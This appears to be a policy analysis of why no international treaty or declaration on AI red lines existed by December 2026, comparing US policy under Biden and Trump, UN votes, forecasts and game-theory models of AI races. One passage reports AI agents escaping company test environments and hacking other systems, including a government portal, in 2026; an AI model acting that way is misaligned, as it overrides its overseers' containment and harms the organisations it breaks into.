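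The Biden administration's record gives the most reason for optimism about a political declaration. The administration had collected 54 endorsements for one text and more than 120 co-sponsors for another, so it knew how to build support and would plausibly have tried again. It is harder to judge whether it would have put a real limit in the next text, given what happened to the nuclear sentence. It had also told supporters of a treaty that clarifying the law came first, and the expert group had not finished that work when Biden left office in January 2025.

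## The case that the 2025 change in US policy was decisive

People who think the change in US policy prevented an international agreement on AI can point out that, between January 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration reversed the US position on most of the international AI texts and bodies that Biden's officials had supported.

### The reversals

The table compares the two periods. It draws mainly on *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, and on two UN records of General Assembly votes. These are the roll call in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) and the summary in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations). Vote totals show how many states voted for, voted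 against and abstained.

| | US position, 2023–2024 | US position, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI | Biden signed it in October 2023 | Trump repealed it on taking office in January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | Biden issued it in October 2024 | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| AI summits | Endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Refused to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 |
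| Assembly vote on military AI | Yes, December 2024 | No, December 2025 (167–5–5) |
| Assembly vote on autonomous weapons | Yes, December 2024 (166–3–15) | No, December 2025 (164–6–7) |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Joined the consensus on the 2024 compact that promised it | Let its creation pass without a vote, August 2025; voted against appointing its members, February 2026 (117–2–2) |
| International AI Safety Report | Backed the first edition | Declined to back the second, February 2026 |

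Vice President JD Vance refused to sign the declaration in Paris, saying that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. The article also pointed out that the declaration seemed to have no enforcement method. Its priorities, such as wider access to AI and less environmental damage from it, committed the 62 states that signed to very little. An administration that would not sign the declaration was unlikely to sign a list of red lines.

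The General Assembly votes allow the closest comparison, because governments voted on the same subjects a year apart. In 2025 the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing the resolution on military AI. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The resolution mainly set up three days of informal talks in Geneva.

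On autonomous weapons, Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is one likely reason the US switched position, along with greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. The 2025 resolution called for further work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations". The Biden administration thought negotiations were premature in 2024, so a similar government might have disliked that phrase too.

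The United States also voted that day against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, which the Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. That vote does not count as a reversal. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, and there was no earlier one on the subject for the Biden administration to have supported.

The administration's position hardened over time, as its treatment of the scientific panel shows. In August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, the Assembly created the panel by consensus, and a Danish diplomat speaking for the European Union welcomed the result, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against them,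 as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel reviews evidence and has no power to dictate anything, and its co-chairs chose to leave policy recommendations out of their first report.

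The safety report is a similar exercise. Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to produce it, according to the UK government. For the second edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the United States had declined to back this edition.

US officials also publicly rejected the whole idea of global rules more than once. On 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, addressed the UN Security Council. He said that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international organisations to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch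 of the UN's Global Dialogue. No American official spoke that week at AI Safety Connect, a side event whose organisers wanted participants to discuss what red lines should look like.

Kratsios repeated the message at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that bodies set up in the name of safety make "tyrannical control" more likely. On 19 November 2026, weeks before the Call's deadline, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

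The administration did send a White House adviser to the first session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But no government could have read her remarks as an invitation to negotiate limits.

### How American support could have led to limits

More people claim that governments would have moved faster with American help than claim outright that Biden's policy would have produced an agreement on red lines. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, told Axios that he wished for "a quicker move towards global governance of AI regime with full U.S. support". Ben Buchanan, who helped write Biden's 2023 agreement with AI companies and has since consulted for Anthropic, describes something similar in domestic policy. He says the White House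 knew that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" and so followed them with an executive order (quoted in Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Both men treat American backing for weak measures as a way to get stronger ones.

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who has led much of the work on autonomous weapons at the UN, takes the same view of talks between governments. He welcomed the two days of consultations in New York authorised by the 2024 resolution, although they had no decision-making power. He said in Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the Geneva talks must lead to a binding instrument as soon as possible, and that forums such as the General Assembly could build momentum for it.

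One way American leadership might have produced limits on AI was by bringing rivals into negotiations. Biden's officials had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, and the United States could still bring rivals together after its policy changed in 2025. On the day of his speech in Shenzhen, Trump said he would meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin for what he called "a historic trilateral meeting", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A president who wanted limits could have used such a meeting to propose them, though Xi and Putin might not have accepted.

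Washington could also make it normal for other governments to sign. The Biden administration had done this with the Political Declaration on military AI, and the Trump administration has since shown a similar ability to attract signatories, though for a different purpose. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Some of these governments might have signed a text on limits if Washington had drafted one, although a statement in favour of growth is much easier to sign.

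American hostility may have discouraged other governments as well. According to the Armenian news site Mitk.am (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the British government's thinking said it wanted more cooperation on AI but worried that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. If that fear was common, the change in US policy kept other governments from signing too.

The third mechanism is shared testing, where the United States would have been hardest to replace. A ban would rely on common tests, which require access to the most advanced models, and most of those belong to American companies. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China. Under Trump, the American AI safety institute, which had hosted the international network's first meeting,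 was renamed and became what Sanger calls "a bit player". Mitk.am reports that by September 2026 the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had cleared them.

Money was probably not the obstacle to an agreement on red lines. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, to fund a common system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals. The US government could also have paid for common safety tests.

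### From guidelines to a treaty: the nuclear case

The fourth mechanism matters most to the argument that the 2025 policy change was decisive, because it is the only one that ends in a treaty. Governments sometimes turn "soft law", meaning rules they accept without legal obligation, into binding rules. Officials agree on definitions while little is at stake, and their agencies get used to applying those definitions. When a treaty later becomes politically possible, its drafters already have wording that governments know and can accept.

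For example, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on how countries should warn each other about radioactive releases. In January 1985 the agency published non-binding guidelines, rather than a treaty, on which events a country should report and what information it should give its neighbours.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks, using the guidelines as a basis. The IAEA's member states adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Both superpowers signed it on the day it opened for signature, and it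 entered into force a month later.

The existing guidelines clearly saved time. But they had been in place for fifteen months before the explosion without leading to a treaty, so the shock of the explosion contributed at least as much as the guidelines did. The convention was also easy to accept, because it obliges states to share information about accidents but not to give up any reactors. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remains voluntary. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force.

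A defender of the policy-turn explanation can argue that AI could have followed the same path, because the shock came in 2026. That summer, AI agents escaped from the closed environments where companies were testing them and hacked into other companies' systems, as Sanger recounts. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If officials who shared the Biden administration's approach had spent 2025 agreeing on guidelines for reporting such incidents, governments alarmed in July could have moved at the pace of 1986 and adopted a convention by December.

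This is about the most favourable timetable for the view that the policy change was decisive, and it leads only to a duty to report incidents. The red lines that the Call's organisers listed as examples would require governments and companies to give something up, such as AI that copies itself without permission. A reporting duty might have made such a ban easier to agree later, but the nuclear case gives no evidence that this would have happened within months.

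### Almost everything the United States withdrew was non-binding

A serious objection to this case is that even if Washington had kept every position in the table's middle column, no government would have been under any new international obligation in December 2026. The executive order and the memorandum were domestic, and the summit declaration, the Assembly resolutions, the scientific panel and the safety report created no legal duties. Losing them seems unlikely, by itself, to explain the absence of a treaty.

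On autonomous weapons, the American position on binding rules hardly changed. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a binding instrument in Geneva in November 2026 and supported voluntary guidelines. Biden's delegation had asked for a non-binding code of conduct in the same talks five years earlier. The Trump administration inherited the refusal to accept binding rules and added a vote against a resolution.

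The voting record also gives little sign that American support influenced Russia or China. In 2023 Russia voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's committee on disarmament and China abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In the full Assembly, Russia again voted no and China again abstained in both 2024, when the United States voted yes, and 2025, when it voted no. This is weak evidence, since an American vote for a non-binding resolution puts no real pressure on other governments, but it is what one would expect if Russia and China were deciding for their own reasons.

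The United States also could not block anything in the General Assembly, where majorities decide. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons each got more than 160 votes without US support. Supporters could have tried to pass a resolution opening negotiations, the organisers' most modest goal, over American objections. Bruun and colleagues suggest that they held back on autonomous weapons because governments were waiting for the Geneva expert group, whose mandate ran until the end of 2026. That mandate dates from November 2023, and Biden's officials had welcomed it.

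The best reply is that non-binding agreement was the only way to reach a binding one. A treaty on autonomous weapons needed Russia's consent in Geneva, and American ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Given these obstacles, a government that wanted binding limits would have started with declarations, common tests and scientific reports, as the Biden administration did. In 2023 the State Department described its own proposal on autonomous weapons as a step that any binding instrument would require. On this account, the 2025 policy change removed the preparation for a treaty, and that loss matters even though no treaty yet existed.

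This reply is right that the non-binding measures could have had value beyond their legal force. But even if they were the only route to a treaty, they might still not have led to one, because the obstacles that ruled out a treaty in 2025 would still have been there at the end of the preparation. Defenders of the policy-turn explanation therefore need evidence that preparation was making Russia and American senators more willing to accept a treaty.

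### What would show that the route was open

American planning documents would be the most direct evidence. If instructions to diplomats from 2023 or 2024 described the Political Declaration as the first stage of a binding agreement, and set a date or condition for the second stage, the case that the 2025 change was decisive would be much stronger. Most such documents remain secret for years. The public record contains the State Department's remark about preparatory work, but also the 2024 US submission to the UN, which objected to a treaty on many grounds other than timing.

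If the argument is right, successive texts should also have become firmer, but the Political Declaration became looser between February and November 2023 and lost its sentence on nuclear weapons. Domestic policy supports the argument better, because the White House moved from voluntary pledges in July 2023 to legally binding reporting duties that October. But Biden could take that step alone, as Trump could when he reversed it. In September 2026 Trump signed a new set of voluntary pledges with many of the same companies. If these had led to binding rules as quickly as the first set did, the policy change would have delayed binding domestic rules by about three years. Sanger notes that the new pledges go further than Biden's in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts into their development process.

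A third sign would be a rival agreeing to give up an option it wanted. China's signature on the Bletchley and Paris declarations does not count, because neither text ruled out anything China planned to do. It would have been much better evidence if China had accepted common tests of its most advanced models, or if Russia had stopped voting against the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Either might have happened during the 23 months left in the continuity scenario, but nobody can observe those months.

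Even if governments had been willing to negotiate a treaty, it would probably have taken too long to meet the December 2026 deadline. The nuclear convention came seven and a half years after Three Mile Island, and only after a second, much worse accident. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Biden's officials wanted the expert group to finish its work before anyone considered negotiations, so the first natural opportunity to open them was the CCW conference of November 2026. If diplomats had then needed two years to agree on a text, and ratification had taken three, as it did for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty would have entered into force around the end of 2031. By this rough and fairly optimistic estimate, the policy change may have delayed a later treaty, but it almost certainly did not prevent one from being in force by the deadline.

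A political declaration needed far less time. Biden's officials had gone from launching the Political Declaration to 54 endorsements in thirteen months, two months less than the Call allowed. A text was also available. According to Mitk.am, 22 countries backed a declaration by Finland and Norway in September 2026 that called for human control of the most advanced AI and proposed a global system of oversight, but the United States and Britain did not. The Trump administration's refusal is enough to explain why the United States did not sign. But the policy change was decisive only if a Biden-style government would have signed, which is plausible for the principle of human control and much less certain for global oversight.

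## The case that rivalry and economics had already settled the outcome

If rivalry and money had already ruled out firm limits, it matters less whether a Biden-style government would have signed a text like the Finnish and Norwegian one. According to this structural explanation, any president elected in 2024 would have faced the same rivals abroad and the same AI industry at home. Several observers said much of this before Trump took office, so they were not fitting their view to the result.

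### What observers expected before Trump took office

Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), a comment published the day before the US election, predicted that keeping the American lead in AI would be "a central aim of either administration". It said that neither candidate seemed likely to oppose AI becoming a strategic asset for national security. It also said that deadlock in Congress would probably prevent new laws, and that industry would remain "the pivotal force" in American AI whoever won.

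The think tank, however, doubted that Trump could rally American allies behind international rules on technology as effectively as Harris might. This difference would have mattered little for a treaty that needed the support of both China and the Senate, but it could have mattered a good deal for a political declaration.

A month earlier, Csernatoni (2024) doubted in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that governments divided by values and geopolitical competition could agree on a single enforceable framework. She thought the prospects of stronger regulation at the coming Paris summit were "even dimmer" than at earlier ones, because its organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth. This supports the structural view, since it shows that the French hosts were putting growth first before the American election. But she warned that the election could lead to "a sharp change in direction".

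After Trump won, the Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy* (2024) described common ground between him and Biden on national security and American leadership in AI. Just Security, an American website on law and security policy, expected change to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

These predictions were more accurate about American aims than about American diplomacy. The Carnegie essay judged the American AI safety institute secure because both parties supported it, but the institute soon lost much of its influence. Just Security called the Paris summit a test of whether the new administration would accept limited cooperation with China, and Vance refused to sign the summit's declaration. Analysts who reasoned from lasting American interests underestimated how willing a new administration would be to reject even weak texts. This counts against the claim that it made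 no difference who was president, but a treaty may still have been out of reach.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus also estimate the chances of an agreement, and the site combines their answers. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* concerns a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A related question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers only whether the two countries will have signed one.

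| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties, later in 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| Both have signed, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed, later in 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Before the election, forecasters put the chance of a treaty by 2030 at 20%. That included any treaty in force by the end of 2026, the Call's deadline, so they must have thought the chance of meeting the deadline was no higher, and probably much lower.

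Metaculus put the chance of a treaty by 2030 at 20% in October 2024 and 19% in July 2025, after Vance's refusal in Paris. This small fall understates the election's effect, because the October forecast already allowed for a Trump victory. If forecasters gave each candidate an even chance of winning, their 20% was the average of one estimate for each winner, and 19% under Trump implies about 21% under Harris. The lowest figure that Metaculus showed in 2025, 16%, would imply about 24% under Harris. On that reading, the election lowered the chance of a treaty by up to eight percentage points, but a Harris victory would still have left a 76% chance of no treaty by 2030.

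The estimate for signature fell further, from 35% on Metaculus in January 2025 to 26% later that year. Perhaps forecasters thought a president's attitude matters more for signature than for ratification. But each question had only about twenty forecasters, so a few changes of mind could have produced these movements.

### Why rivals race

The rivalry argument is easiest to follow as a game between two states. Each chooses either to restrain itself, by accepting a limit on AI, or to race. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They show what one state gets, and higher is better.

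| What the two states do | Payoff without shared harm | Payoff with a shared harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| It restrains itself while its rival races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 |

If racing causes no harm that both states share, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

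*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* supports a treaty but concedes that each country may be unwilling to regulate AI for fear of giving the other an advantage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published the month before the 2024 US election, lists cooperation as a major challenge and describes how tempting it is for powerful actors to see AI as a race.

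If racing is dangerous for everyone, for example because hurried developers lose control of a system, both states' payoffs fall by a shared harm, *d*, whenever at least one of them races. If the rival restrains itself, racing yields 4 − *d*, which is worse than the 3 from restraint once *d* is greater than 1. If the rival races, the harm happens anyway, so racing (1 − *d*) still beats restraint (0 − *d*). With *d* = 2, each state therefore does best by matching its rival, since restraint beats racing by 3 to 2 when the rival restrains itself and racing beats restraint by −1 to −2 when the rival races.

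There are now two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because in either one a state would lose by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on how much the states trust each other. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 1/*d*. That threshold is 80% when *d* is 1.25, 50% when *d* is 2, and 25% when *d* is 4.

Rivalry therefore guarantees a race only if governments believe the shared harm is small. If they believe it is large, they may still race, but only because they distrust each other, and better inspections or a record of kept promises could reduce that distrust.

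The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed both kinds of game in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its rivals less safe. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by restraining themselves alone, and have more reason to expect restraint from the other side. He thought the dilemma was worse when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

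AI's military and civilian uses are unusually hard to tell apart. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because these uses are so closely connected, and often so similar, that inspectors checking compliance would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

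James Fearon, whose work on counterfactuals was used earlier, argues in the same collection that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear power that fell behind could still deter an invasion. If he is right, the game's payoff of 0 for restraint while the rival races may be too low. If that payoff is raised to 0.5 before a shared harm of 2 is subtracted, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three, instead of one in two. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right.

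Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, find the same two kinds of game with a more detailed model. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

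A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable too. For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 3. Restraint can then last only if both countries put *c* above 3.

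Other researchers think the danger is great enough that countries could have reason to cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is so dangerous that it resembles the second game, which depends on trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation. These arguments show what governments might sensibly do if they accepted the researchers' view of the danger, but they do not show that governments accepted it.

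An election can change what a government believes about the danger. Biden's officials endorsed the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm, while Kratsios later dismissed such concerns, so the change in policy may have lowered the American estimate of *d*. Defenders of the structural explanation can reply that Biden's officials did not act as if the harm outweighed the value of being ahead. Their national security memorandum of October 2024 prioritized American leadership in AI, and they tightened export controls on advanced chips. But a government that distrusts its rival will race even if it thinks the danger is great, so their conduct doesn't reveal how large they thought the harm was.

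### How commercial returns make restraint harder

Companies can profit from better AI long before anyone wins a race to AGI. Abraham and colleagues include these earnings in a second version of their model, which runs over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect whatever returns their existing AI brings. Let *C* be a country's return in such a round when neither accelerates, and *F* its return when it accelerates alone. If each country chooses a pace once and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable only if

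*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + (*F* − *C*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the earlier example, the shared cost had to exceed 3. If accelerating alone also earns one extra unit per round, and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the expected extra earnings are 9 and the shared cost must exceed 12. A modest commercial advantage can therefore make restraint much harder if it lasts for many rounds. Restraint is more likely when countries can respond to each other's choices, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. That threat works only if they can detect cheating and the returns from mutual restraint are high enough compared with those from a race.

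Investment after January 2025 may partly reflect the change in US policy, so earlier figures are more useful for judging what economics had already settled. Abraham and colleagues cite 2023 estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a projection from the same year of $200 billion in annual private investment. The first figure is highly speculative, but investors were already paying for a share of any gains. According to Just Security, the United States attracted about $66 billion in AI investment in 2023, compared with $9.5 billion for the European Union and the United Kingdom together. A limit that slowed AI development everywhere would therefore have put about seven times as much annual investment at risk in the United States as in the EU and UK combined.

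AI companies also had access to both parties. Chatham House noted that Biden's government put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet on a 22-member advisory board on AI and security. The safety reports that Biden's executive order required went to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said she was "not a regulator". Just Security reported that after the election Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. That December OpenAI, which had until recently declined to work with the American military, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Anduril.

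But the companies did not all agree on regulation. Chatham House observed that Biden's government had courted executives who spoke in favour of it, while Trump's allies in the industry tended to oppose it. The industry would have had influence under either president, but the election helped determine which part of it had the most.

### Which red lines would have been expensive

The economic argument is strongest for limits that would cost developers a lot. The clearest example is a proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue safely. Such a halt would remove much of the future growth that investors are paying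 for.

By contrast, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost AI companies almost nothing, since few of them can have expected revenue from that use. A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse would require filters and testing, but no major developer's profits depend on such images. Limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would mostly affect governments and their suppliers, so security interests explain resistance to these limits better than the cost to the wider AI industry.

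How much some other limits would burden companies depends on their wording. A company that runs its AI on its own servers can usually keep the ability to shut it down. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot switch off every copy, so a strict shutdown rule could end that business model. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission would be a small burden if companies could authorise copying in advance, but a larger one if a person had to approve each copy.

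Compliance costs therefore cannot explain why governments failed to agree even on limits that developers could have met at little expense. The risk of exposing secrets during inspections could have deterred governments from signing a treaty, but a political declaration need not include inspections. Governments may also have refused these limits for fear of setting a precedent for more expensive ones. The American delegation feared such a precedent when it opposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI. But Biden's officials had supported similar texts, so this fear seems to reflect the 2025 change in policy more than any lasting American interest.

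### The Cold War objection

The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals too, and they still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries accepted restraint because they recognised a shared danger. In terms of the game, both sides believed *d* was large, and they found ways to check on each other. So hostility between great powers does not by itself rule out a treaty on red lines.

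Defenders of the structural explanation can answer that AI is harder to check than nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs facilities that outsiders can observe and that serve a narrow range of purposes, while AI is part of the civilian economy. This answer is convincing for rules about how people use a finished model, but weaker for rules about the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher compares an AI treaty to the strategic arms reduction treaties. The parties would shut down data centres instead of dismantling nuclear weapons, and would check that the others did the same.

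This comparison may not help the Call much, though. Limits on large data centres might be among the easiest to verify, but they would also be among the most expensive for developers. A treaty would need either governments willing to accept that expense or a better way to verify the cheaper limits.

### The objection from 2023 and 2024

Despite the same rivalry, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and held talks on AI. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognised in November 2023 that formal talks were needed and held the first in Geneva six months later. The paper calls the results "modest" and names the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons as the most significant.

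That agreement came despite considerable suspicion. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing had been almost convinced the other side was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons.

The structural explanation for the joint statement of November 2024 is that neither government wanted to hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. Rivals can agree when neither would gain by racing alone. This is plausible, but it weakens the structural explanation, because a ban on AI control of nuclear launches is one of the Call's own examples. If rivalry left room for a joint statement on that example in 2024, it is unclear why it would have ruled out a broader declaration in 2026.

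A lasting rivalry also cannot, by itself, explain why American behaviour changed in 2025. But the outcome in question is an agreement, not the American votes, and no treaty on red lines existed before or after the policy change. Rivalry is a good candidate for explaining why there was no treaty in either period. The same argument fails for a declaration, because the two administrations treated declarations so differently.

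### Would the explanation have fitted any result?

The game-theory model can't explain why governments did or didn't sign a treaty if the analyst chooses the harm and the level of trust after seeing the result, because it then fits either outcome. Its proponents can now say that the danger seemed too small or that trust was too low, but if governments had signed, the same people could have said that the shared danger had made restraint rational.

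The structural explanation is useful only if its defenders say beforehand which limits rivalry rules out. A reasonable version would predict that rivals accept limits that require them to give up little, refuse limits that require them to give up a lot and are hard to check, and behave this way no matter who governs in Washington. The nuclear statement of November 2024 fits the first prediction. Autonomous weapons fit the second, since Biden's officials also opposed a binding treaty on them. The third prediction fits the evidence poorly, because American votes at the UN reversed within a year, and governments did not jointly adopt even the least demanding red lines by the deadline.

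The next change of president will test this explanation again. In June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit the development of the most advanced AI before 2029, the year Trump's term ends, at 9%. If rivalry and money explain the failure, a successor who favours international rules should find such an agreement nearly as hard to reach. A quick agreement in 2029 would be strong evidence against this explanation, unless a serious accident or another shock had first changed what both governments believed about the danger.

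## Would a government continuing Biden's policy have accepted binding limits?

President Biden favoured international rules. In the five months before he left office in January 2025, his administration signed a binding treaty on AI and forbade American security agencies to use AI in certain ways. Both decisions suggest that a government continuing his policy might have gone further than his administration's record in Geneva implies. The state of Congress, and what Biden's officials have said since leaving office, suggest otherwise.

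### The treaty that Biden's government signed

The United States helped negotiate the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and the United States is an observer. The convention requires its parties to apply principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability to AI, give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to seek a remedy, and assess the risks of AI systems before and during use.

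Article 16 comes closest to setting a red line. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it may decide that none is needed.

The convention's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks but can choose how, and must declare its choice. Norway declared that it would apply the same obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Press reports during the talks said that American negotiators wanted to exclude companies unless a government opted to include them, and that the European Commission wanted companies covered. The final wording is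 a compromise that gave the United States most of the freedom it had asked for.

Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes research on unreleased AI systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. It therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, and it might not have covered the company tests from which AI agents escaped in 2026.

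By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, still including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by the Council's member states, which do not include the EU. Britain, Norway and Switzerland have not ratified it either, so the delay is not unique to the United States. The United States took almost five years to ratify an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the 2001 convention on cybercrime. At that pace, even a willing government would not have ratified the AI convention until 2029.

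The American signature shows that Biden's officials were willing to accept a binding treaty on AI. But that treaty did not cover defence, let each government decide how to deal with its own companies, and contained none of the shared bans that the Global Call's organisers wanted.

### Bans on American agencies

Biden issued his national security memorandum on AI seven weeks later, on 24 October 2024. Much of it was about using AI more. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in mid-2025 on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the United States led in developing AI but was "behind the curve" in adopting it for national security. A companion framework, however, listed things that the security agencies must not use AI to do. Among other things, they could not use it to:

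- track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" that the Constitution protects;
- "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech or access to a lawyer;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
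- remove the human from actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans restate existing law, as the word "unlawfully" shows. Others, such as the ban on inferring someone's religion from biometric data, seem to have gone further. The administration usually prohibited only what was already illegal, so this list is a partial exception.

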